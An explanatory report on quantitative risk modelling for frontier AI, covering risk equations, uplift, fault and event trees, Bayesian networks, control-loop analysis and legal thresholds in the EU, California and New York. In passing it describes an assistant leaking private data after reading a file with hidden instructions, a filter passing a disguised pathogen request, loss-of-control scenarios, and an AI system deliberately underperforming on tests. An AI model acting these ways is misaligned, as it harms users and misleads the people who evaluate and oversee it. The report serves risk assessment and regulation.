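# Risk modelling for large-scale societal harms from frontier AI: methods, evidence and expert workshops

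## What a risk model is and why AI developers are asked for one

A risk model traces, step by step, how something dangerous could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Engineers and regulators have used such models for decades in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Researchers are now trying to build them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and European regulators have begun to press developers to build them too.

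*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts of risk modelling scenario building and risk estimation. A scenario is one specified chain of events leading from a source of danger to a harm. Estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to that chain. Neither part is much use alone, because an estimate made without a scenario tends to reflect whatever was easy to measure, and decision-makers cannot weigh a scenario against anything else until it has an estimate.

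### Capability, risk and harm

Suppose an AI system can write working ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. This is a capability, and it hasn't yet harmed anyone. The harm would be a hospital losing its patient records, cancelling operations and paying a ransom. For that to happen, a criminal group would have to target the hospital, get access to the AI system, bypass its safeguards, break into the hospital's network and find that the hospital has no usable backups. The risk is the likelihood of this whole chain of events combined with the damage it would cause.

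In safety engineering, risk means the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as defined in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers this definition for frontier AI to the broader one in ISO 31000, a general management standard. ISO 31000 defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

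The capability itself is a risk source, or hazard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of an expert workshop, stresses that a risk source is not yet a risk. How much the ability to write ransomware matters depends heavily on whether hospitals keep good offline backups, so a test score cannot show how dangerous a system is. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its outputs.

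AI companies' safety policies mostly focus on what a system can do. Companies set a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, then test whether a new system has reached it. They take this approach because they can test their own systems but not outside institutions such as hospitals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that such policies leave out who the attackers are, whom they choose to attack and how the damage comes about. Two abilities that look harmless in separate tests may also be dangerous in combination.

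### The equation, baseline risk and uplift

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as a product of three terms:

**Risk = how often a chain of events starts × the probability that it succeeds × the harm if it does**

For deliberate attacks, they split the first term in two: the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI may increase the number of attackers by drawing new people into crime, and the number of attempts by letting existing criminals work faster.

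The ransomware case shows how the arithmetic runs. The figures below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 16 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The left-hand column gives the baseline risk, which is the risk when AI provides no meaningful help. Uplift, here $40 million a year, is the change from that baseline when the attackers use an AI system of a given capability. No factor in the table rises by more than 60 per cent, but the total triples because the increases multiply. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would see it rise from 5 to 6 per cent and might reasonably conclude that AI made little difference.

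A companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of uplift that roughly match the rows of the table. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims.

Murray and colleagues build their baseline from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and then have a specialist review each scenario. They also note that the idea of a baseline fits loss of control badly. A scenario in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system cannot occur without AI, so there is no baseline to subtract.

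A single expected-loss figure also hides whether the damage comes from frequent small events or rare large ones. An expected loss of $20 million a year could mean ten hospital attacks a year at $2 million each, or one $20 billion disaster every thousand years, and governments would treat those as different problems. Murray and colleagues therefore give ranges for each term and report the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount. Numerical estimates like these are also much easier to test than a forecast that risk will rise "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals stay flat, that is evidence against the model.

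### How nuclear power and aviation came to quantify risk

Nuclear engineers needed to estimate the risk of a disaster too rare for them to count past cases. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work backwards from a failure, and event trees, which work forwards from a first event. Four years later, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. According to Touzet and colleagues, the accident raised the standing of the probabilistic method because traditional analysis had struggled to predict that kind of interaction.

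Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Under guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988, failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one in 114,155 aircraft years of continuous flight. With a thousand aircraft always in the air, that would be about one such failure a century. The limit applies to failure conditions in the aircraft, so it does not cover crashes from every cause.

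Both industries kept their older pass-or-fail tests alongside the probabilities. A reactor design must survive a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe, and an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues report that the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probabilistic estimates as evidence for certification at all, on the ground that nobody can verify them. This serious objection applies to AI developers too, but they have no equivalent of the Navy's option to test a hull under pressure. Nobody can yet offer comparable guarantees about how a large neural network will behave.

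### Why the older methods do not transfer directly

According to Jackson and colleagues, the risks of AI are hard to model because its capabilities are open-ended and change quickly, and because the harm depends on people and circumstances.

A classical analysis starts with a list of possible failures, but such a list is less reliable for an open-ended system. Reactor engineers know what the parts are and can work out in advance most of the ways they fail. A general-purpose AI system can do things its developer never listed, and users connect it to tools and settings the developer never saw. It also has no set of parts to inspect. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit billions or trillions of internal values to data and do not have a blueprint of the resulting logic.

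AI systems change quickly, which shortens the time that evidence about them stays useful. Failure data on a pump stay useful as long as the pump's design stays the same. Murray and colleagues observe that the most thorough tests of AI systems, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI, apply to one model and soon go out of date. Existing AI risk standards are also dated. Ziosi and colleagues find that they mostly address narrow systems built for one task, and that the science on frontier systems has not settled.

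The dependence on people is perhaps the hardest of these to remove through engineering. Attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords, and the failure of the first hundred attempts shapes the next one. A model that treated attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, would understate the chance of an eventual break-in. Defenders learn too, and they also have AI, so the success rate in the equation can rise or fall even if the AI system doesn't change.

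AI modellers can still break a rare disaster into steps, but they lack the stable failure statistics that nuclear engineers could use to quantify each step.

### What the EU and the Seoul commitments ask of developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale and do significant damage to the public or the EU market. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2), model the risk from those scenarios using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.3), and estimate the probability and severity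 of the harm (Measure 3.4). They must then report the results to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

What counts as state of the art is unclear. The glossary in the July 2025 text defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but the text names no method, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement among researchers on which methods are best. The Code also leaves open how developers express their risk estimates. One developer may rate a risk as "moderate" while another gives a probability range and a sum in euros, and a regulator would have trouble comparing the two. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that this difficulty already exists in biology, where providers' evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

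The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their specific obligations, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies may still decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

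However, enforcement does not supply the missing definition. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the terms the Office enforces still partly follow the providers' own criteria, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation. That seems right for risk modelling in particular, because the Office can demand to see a model but has no agreed standard for judging whether it is bad.

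Before the EU made its request, sixteen AI developers signed the looser Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Like the EU request, the commitments call for risk assessment and leave the method open. Many of the company policies described above followed from them, and some American states have since passed statutes with numerical definitions of catastrophe. Britain has yet to define harms and acceptable risks, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the need to do so first in its list of regulatory gaps.

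Governments ask for estimates in advance because waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. But acting early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. A risk model is one way to act on incomplete evidence while letting others check the assumptions.

### Which harms the models cover

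The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also tells developers to consider other threats, including those to public mental health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes. Researchers have studied a narrower set of risks. Jackson and colleagues cover catastrophic misuse in the cyber and CBRN domains and some forms of loss of control, but leave out labour displacement and algorithmic bias.

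The equation is a poor fit for slow, diffuse harms such as job losses. Thousands of employers make small decisions, often not to hire, so there are no distinct attempts to count and no moment at which the chain succeeds. Job losses also affect later employment, since lost wages reduce spending, displaced workers retrain and governments change their policies. The baseline is disputed too, because it would require knowing how many jobs there would have been without AI. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for harms of this sort, which build up through cascading effects over time.

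Modellers leave such harms out because risk models are poorly suited to them, but the harms may still be very large. Bengio and colleagues put risks to labour markets and human autonomy in a separate category called "systemic risks". The term can be confusing because the Code uses it for cyberattacks and bioweapons.

### Three kinds of input

Analysts estimate the numbers in a risk model from experiments, historical records and expert judgement. Experiments include benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI. They show what a system can do under test conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would use that ability to cause harm, or with what result.

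Historical records, such as incident databases and threat intelligence, give more direct evidence of how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, and therefore of the baseline. But organisations report selectively and seldom record what part AI played. Jackson and colleagues add that the baseline is becoming harder to estimate, because as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, records of attacks carried out without it will become hard to find.

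Expert judgement fills the gaps. In the ransomware case, analysts might know how a system scored on a hacking test and how many hospitals were attacked last year, but they would still need someone to estimate how a system with that score would change the success rate of attacks. Eliciting these estimates well takes time and a skilled facilitator, and experts have biases. Experts also need test results or real incidents to reason from, so gaps in that evidence weaken their estimates too.

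## Breaking a harm into steps: the formal structures and their limits

Modellers first have to choose which chains to model, such as the ransomware case, in which a criminal group attacks a hospital. Murray and colleagues do this by combining each actor on a list with each target and each type of attack. For cyberattacks, the actors come from the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are sectors that American and British security agencies class as critical infrastructure, such as healthcare and finance. The attack types come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model one by one.

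They then drop implausible pairings, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour combinations that have been common in the past. Among the rest, they look for scenarios in which AI should make the most difference, because it supplies a skill the attackers lack, lets them do far more of the same work, or makes a previously impossible attack possible. Cyber specialists check the selection. This process led to the nine cyber models in the companion study.

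The procedure favours scenarios that resemble past events. Experts have suggested, for example, that an AI agent could attack self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. Nothing like this has happened, so a filter based on history would tend to remove the scenario. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they look only twelve months ahead and expect novel attacks to be a small part of the risk over that period. That assumption seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but it is a poor one for catastrophic misuse, where the worst cases may have no precedent. Still, a written procedure is more than most organisations have, since Ziosi and colleagues find that most do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

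### Searching from the system outwards

Analysts can also start from the AI system instead of from known attackers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) go through a system's "aspects" one at a time: its capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (the tools, inputs and surroundings through which it can act, such as internet access) and the areas of life where harm could occur. The assessor imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level for the system, holding the others fixed, and works out what harm becomes possible. Deeper assessments repeat this for pairs of aspects.

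The assessor also has to consider harm from an AI system's competence, when it succeeds at something nobody wants, and from its incompetence, when it fails at something people rely on. A system that plans well but misreads a safety rule does both at once, and the assessor would not find this case by listing attackers and targets.

The assessor traces a path forwards from each hazard to a harm, and backwards from known harms to the conditions that must come first. In one illustration, an AI assistant takes in an outside file that contains hidden instructions, retrieves it while answering a routine query, and forwards private data to a stranger.

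Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose one of nine likelihood bands instead of giving an exact probability. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity bands, and a fixed table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The method uses bands because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be false precision. This is a good argument for the largest harms. An event that kills a million people warrants attention whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, since the expected deaths would be 1,000 or 100.

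However, AI could double the likelihood of an attack without moving it into a higher band. Risk levels also cannot be added together, so the report card gives the highest level found, and a system with twenty serious risks can get the same headline grade as a system with one. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They concede that a thorough assessment takes a lot of expertise and time, that different assessors may not reach the same result, and that the examples in their workbook may narrow what assessors think of.

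Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives up numbers altogether. Chin describes six risks (CBRN, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict) along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause the harm
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task
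- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both bring the harm about
- **Polarity:** whether one agent or many are involved
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a straight chain or arises from feedback and cascades
- **Reach:** whether the harm spills over onto outsiders
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one

Chin then draws one causal pathway for each risk. Linearity matters most to a modeller because it affects which techniques can work. Chin rates CBRN, cyberattack and sudden loss of control as linear, and recommends traditional methods for linear risks. Chin rates gradual loss of control as non-linear. In its pathway, AI displaces people from paid work, they can no longer afford what they need to live, and they lose control over their lives. The method therefore covers the diffuse harms that Murray and colleagues leave out, but only as a diagram. The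 pathway for geopolitical conflict is even less specific, since any event can be the trigger.

Some of the ratings look doubtful too. Chin classes CBRN harm as mainly confined to those involved in the activity, but an epidemic would also harm people who had no part in it. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that one scenario cannot represent a whole class of risk.

### Fault trees, event trees and their gates

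A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and splits it into causes, then splits those into their own causes. To lock a hospital's files, attackers must get into the network AND run malicious code there. They can get in by deceiving an employee OR by exploiting a software flaw. If the causes are independent, the probabilities combine as follows:

**AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ**

**OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)**

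The OR formula is one minus the chance that every route fails. If deception works with a chance of 0.3 and the software flaw with a chance of 0.2, both fail with a chance of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the attackers get in with a chance of 0.44. Adding the two chances would give 0.5, because it double-counts the cases where both routes work.

The OR gate only fits attackers who can try every route. Murray and colleagues use a separate CHOICE gate where picking one route rules out the rest. For example, an attacker may be able to smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but may not dare try the second after the first for fear of exposure. With the same chances of 0.3 and 0.2 for the two routes, the overall chance of success lies between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how often attackers pick each route. An analyst who used an OR gate here would overstate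 that chance by almost half or more.

A fault tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of causes that together produce the outcome but would not if any one were removed. The hospital tree has two: deception plus malicious code, and a software flaw plus malicious code. Because the code appears in both, a defence that reliably stops it from running prevents the outcome in either case, while better staff training protects only against the deception.

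Event trees work in the opposite direction, from an initial event to its possible consequences. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a developer releasing, without adequate safeguards, a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Some paths end in minor disruption and others in a widespread power failure, so event trees suit cases where one event can lead to very different outcomes. Engineers often combine fault trees and event trees in a "bow-tie" diagram, which shows the causes of a critical event on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers that might stop each.

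In their basic form, both kinds of tree treat each event as something that either happens or doesn't. They also need a list of possible failures, which is hard to complete for an open-ended AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. This is a serious problem when modelling loss of control, but less so for misuse, where criminals have taken most of the steps before.

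A partial repair is to add a leak term, which is the probability that the outcome comes about by some route not in the diagram. Adding a leak of 0.05 to the break-in example raises the chance from 0.44 to about 0.47. Murray and colleagues set their leak terms to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not captured every path. Zero is almost certainly too low, though the right value is hard to determine.

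### A worked attack chain

Once the gates are in place, analysts can split the success rate in the risk equation into a rate for each step. In this invented example, an attack succeeds only if all four of its steps succeed.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of step 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of step 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
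| Chance of step 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.12 | about 0.20 |
| Successes per year | 120 | about 242 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $120 million | about $242 million |

As in the ransomware table, small increases multiply, raising the chance of completing the chain by 68 per cent. Splitting the total also shows where the uplift comes from. If AI only drew in the extra 20 actors, the damage would be $144 million. If it only improved the steps, the damage would be about $202 million.

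AI can add the most risk at steps with a low baseline probability of success. Step 3 already succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so an AI system that guaranteed success at that step would raise the total risk by only a quarter, whereas guaranteeing success at step 1 would double it. Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift for cyber steps whose baseline probability is above 85 per cent.

For defenders, however, halving the probability of any one step halves the overall probability. They should look for the step they can make harder with the least effort, which they cannot identify from the probabilities alone. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) come closer to identifying it by working with attackers' costs. They treat a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 per cent of the resources for an attack, and measure how far AI reduces its cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities, partly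 because analysts who use costs must find a way to convert money, time and knowledge into one unit, but they grant that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift.

Errors multiply across the steps, just as improvements do. If an expert estimates each of the four chances 20 per cent too high, the result roughly doubles, an error as large as the whole effect of AI in the table.

### When one step depends on another

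Multiplying the overall success rates of the steps is only correct if the steps are independent. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 0.25. If every attacker who manages one also manages the other, the chance is 0.5. The gap grows as steps are added. With four such steps, the chance is 0.0625 if they are independent and 0.5 if every attacker who manages one manages them all.

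Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the steps are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that helps write malware probably also helps hide it.

Dependence has the opposite effect on alternative routes. Suppose the routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 both work only against careless victims, and every victim who falls for the second would also fall for the first. The second route then adds nothing, and the chance of a break-in is 0.3 instead of the 0.44 calculated by assuming independence. So assuming independence tends to understate the risk from long chains and overstate the risk from many alternative routes. An analyst cannot correct for this by adjusting every figure in the same direction.

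For the steps of a chain, there is a clean solution, which is to estimate each step on the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded:

**P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)**

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. Murray and colleagues ask for estimates of this kind, which are difficult to make properly because the attackers who get past the first step are not typical of those who began.

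Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of two steps, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. Averaged over all attackers, the success rate at each step is 0.5. But nine-tenths of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled, so their average chance of passing the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance of passing both steps is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. An expert who thinks of attackers in general and answers 0.5 for the second step has unknowingly assumed that the steps are independent, which lowers the result to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

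Even perfect conditional estimates do not account for every dependence between the quantities in a model. More people will presumably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work, and Murray and colleagues say that their models do not capture this. In the worked example, suppose the analysts think it equally likely that there are 50 actors whose attempts succeed 6 per cent of the time or 150 actors whose attempts succeed 18 per cent of the time. The averages are still 100 actors and 12 per cent, which give $120 million when multiplied. But the damage is $30 million in the first case and $270 million in the second, so the expected damage is $150 million, a quarter more.

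Estimates for different steps can also share an error because they rely on the same evidence. If testers fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, the estimates for many steps will be too low, as will those in other scenarios that rely on the same tests. Murray and colleagues expect that if they represented this possibility explicitly, it would dominate every other parameter. They do account for one kind of shared error, which is an expert's optimism or pessimism across steps. When they combine estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws input values at random, they take all the values in a given draw from the same expert.

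Representing every link separately becomes unmanageable as parameters are added, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Touzet and colleagues describe one tool, a function called a copula, which specifies how variables move together while leaving the distribution of each one unchanged. It lets an analyst link two quantities without knowing why they are linked, but someone must still choose the function and the strength of the link, usually with little data. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about such added parameters can defeat the purpose of adding them, which they see as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

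### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which others. It reduces the number of links between steps by representing the causes of those links. In the example of skilled and unskilled attackers, the analyst draws one variable for skill, with an arrow to each step. The two steps then need no arrow between them, because skill accounts for the whole connection.

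Evidence about an effect can also change the estimated probability of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. If an attacker passes the first step, the chance that they are skilled rises from 50 to 90 per cent, which raises the forecast for the second step. A new incident report or test result can update the rest of the model in the same way. This is largely why Murray and colleagues combine their estimates in Bayesian networks that contain parts of fault and event trees, and why other researchers have used Bayesian networks to set risk limits.

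The analyst has to draw the arrows correctly, however, and Touzet and colleagues point out that the graph is a strong assumption that is hard to check. Murray and colleagues do not use a full network in which every variable depends on all the others, because it would take too much computation.

The tables of probabilities grow fast too. If an event depends on one yes-or-no cause, the analyst needs two probabilities, one for each state of the cause. Each further cause doubles the number, so three causes require 8 and ten require 1,024, which is more questions than any panel of experts will answer about a single event. A common shortcut, the "noisy OR" gate, gives each cause its own chance of producing the event and combines these with the OR formula, so ten causes need only ten numbers. But it assumes that the causes act independently, which brings back some of the problem the network was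 supposed to solve.

A Bayesian network also cannot contain a feedback loop, such as the one that forms when attackers and defenders learn from each other. The arrows must never lead back to where they started, or two probabilities would each depend on the other.

### Control loops and adapting defenders

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which may or may not involve broken parts. The analyst draws the system as control loops, showing who controls what, which commands they can give and what feedback they get, and then looks for commands that would be dangerous to give, to withhold or to give at the wrong time.

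Touzet and colleagues apply it to the release of a large language model. An automated filter checks whether the model's answers comply with company policy, and a policy team monitors the system and can step in. The unsafe action occurs when the filter approves a disguised request for a biological laboratory protocol and the human override comes late, so a malicious actor gets instructions for making a pathogen. Every part may have worked as designed, with the filter applying its rules and the team reacting at its usual speed. An analyst who looked only for broken components would then find nothing to put in a fault tree.

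The stock market "Flash Crash" of May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for gradual loss of control, was a similar accident. A single large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms. Share prices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and then recovered, all in less than half an hour.

STPA requires somebody to be in control, which fits a company running a model on its own servers much better than a model that anyone can download and run privately. It also produces a list of unsafe actions without probabilities, so its results cannot be used directly in the risk equation. It is probably most useful for finding scenarios that trees would miss, which analysts can then try to quantify by other means.

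Most quantitative models describe a likely attack against an assumed defence at one point in time. Jackson and colleagues note that the defence changes both during a single attack, which may last for weeks as each side responds to the other, and from month to month, as general practice on both sides shifts. Suppose that in the worked example defenders notice the rise in attacks and, halfway through the year, cut the chance of step 4 from 0.6 to 0.3. The year's damage would be about $181 million instead of $242 million, so a model whose numbers were all correct in January would overestimate the damage by a third.

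One way to represent feedback without a forbidden loop is to give each variable a separate copy for each period. Attacks in January can then influence defences in February, which influence attacks in March, and no arrow points back in time. However, ten variables over twelve months become 120, and modellers have to estimate how each month depends on the one before. Markov models, which describe a system as moving between defined states with set probabilities, have the same problem. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible states, and Murray and colleagues observe that the data needed for such models are rarely available.

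Another approach is agent-based modelling, in which a computer program simulates many attackers and defenders who follow rules and react to one another. The analyst runs the program repeatedly to see what happens. These models can represent learning directly, but the modeller has to supply the rules of behaviour, and there is probably even less evidence about how criminals adapt than about how often they succeed.

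Murray and colleagues settle for a static network and a one-year horizon because data is scarce. The easier alternative to a dynamic model is to rebuild a static one often, but participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

### How finely to divide a chain

The worked example has four steps, but it could as easily have been divided into two or twenty. Murray and colleagues give three reasons for using more steps. Experts can answer a narrow question without considering many factors at once, a narrow step is easier to match to a single benchmark, and a detailed chain shows where an attack is most likely to fail.

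They also give reasons against breaking a harm into steps. An expert who estimates how often a state-backed group gets into a certain kind of network can draw on the group's record, which includes methods the expert could not name. If the analyst divides the question into phishing, software flaws and stolen passwords, the estimate leaves out break-ins that rely on a bribed employee. Experts may also picture different attacks, with one imagining a slow, quiet intrusion and another a fast, noisy one. If the analyst then averages their answers for each step, the result may not describe any attack that somebody would carry out.

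Small biases also compound. If the estimate for each step is 10 per cent too high, the overall probability is 46 per cent too high for a four-step chain and 2.6 times the correct value for a ten-step chain. Random errors partly cancel, but a shared tendency to overrate AI pushes every estimate in the same direction.

Murray and colleagues divide a step until an expert can estimate it and it captures the different ways AI could help. They leave out steps that an attack doesn't need. They also don't divide a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

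The workshop participants were more sceptical of detail. They argued that where evidence is sparse and noisy, a detailed model may give a false sense of accuracy while its result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can support. Some preferred to combine several weak signals into an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten. Murray is an author of both papers, so the two views do not come from entirely separate groups. How much detail is useful depends largely on what the model is for. An analyst looking for the weakest step in an attack needs the steps, even with rough numbers attached, while one who only wants an overall estimate may do better with fewer steps.

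### Why partial coverage tends to give a lower bound

A detailed scenario takes so much work that analysts can model only a few. Murray and colleagues say they had to sacrifice breadth for depth, and they do not estimate total risk. The damage from separate scenarios adds up and cannot be negative, so the total for the modelled scenarios should be no higher than the total for all scenarios. The workshop participants therefore regarded the estimates from many current methods as lower bounds.

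Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack methods. For loss of control, modellers have no past cases to help them identify scenarios that might be missing.

Omissions within a scenario also lead to underestimates of risk. Leaving out the leak term excludes unknown routes. Murray and colleagues also collect estimates that describe uncertainty about the average outcome rather than the full spread of outcomes, so these estimates probably understate the risk when a few rare disasters account for most of the harm. They recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

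Even so, the true value can fall below a lower-bound estimate. One badly overestimated step can push a partial total above the true one, and overlapping scenarios can count the same attack twice. The reasoning is also weaker for uplift than for total damage, because AI helps defenders too. It may reduce the damage in some of the missing scenarios, so adding them could lower the total uplift.

Jackson and colleagues consider lower-bound estimates good enough for comparing interventions or finding the main routes to harm, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $200 million a year and a developer modelled only some of the relevant scenarios. A result of $242 million would be good evidence that the risk exceeds the limit, but a result of $120 million would be inconclusive, because the unmodelled scenarios could easily add another $80 million.

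## Defining intolerable risk: thresholds in law, company policy and probability models

The $200 million limit in that example is hypothetical, and none of the main AI laws contains one like it. A complete limit on risk would state a size of harm, the highest acceptable probability of that harm, and what a developer must do when a system exceeds that probability. The laws and company policies written so far each specify only some of these.

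### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would therefore qualify. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues gives the limit as more than 50 deaths and omits serious injuries.

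The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

These conditions exclude much of what cyber modellers study. In the ransomware case, a criminal group picks the hospital and directs the attack, so a human is overseeing it and the damage probably wouldn't count, however large. A thousand separate attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without any one incident coming near the limit.

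New York's original RAISE Act used different figures from California's, setting the limit at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the New York State Senate's text. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's definition, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The new wording takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026).

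Neither state gives a probability, so a "foreseeable and material" risk could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Crossing the threshold also does not automatically stop a release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they define their own capability thresholds and how they respond to the results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, overstates the law by describing it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

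The EU's Code of Practice sets no threshold for the size or probability of harm, but it does attach a consequence to unacceptable risk. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, they set measurable tiers for it, including at least one that the model has not reached. For the four risks that every signatory must examine, the tiers must describe what the model can do, and developers may add estimates of risk. The Code requires developers to estimate their models' risks, but not to set a numerical limit on them.

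Developers also choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they choose in advance, so that they cannot relax the standard just before a release. This constrains developers, but they could still set the limit too high from the start.

### What AI companies count as dangerous

Company policies define thresholds by describing dangerous abilities. Jackson and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds that developers published in 2024 and 2025. Several concern zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so the wording goes out of date quickly.

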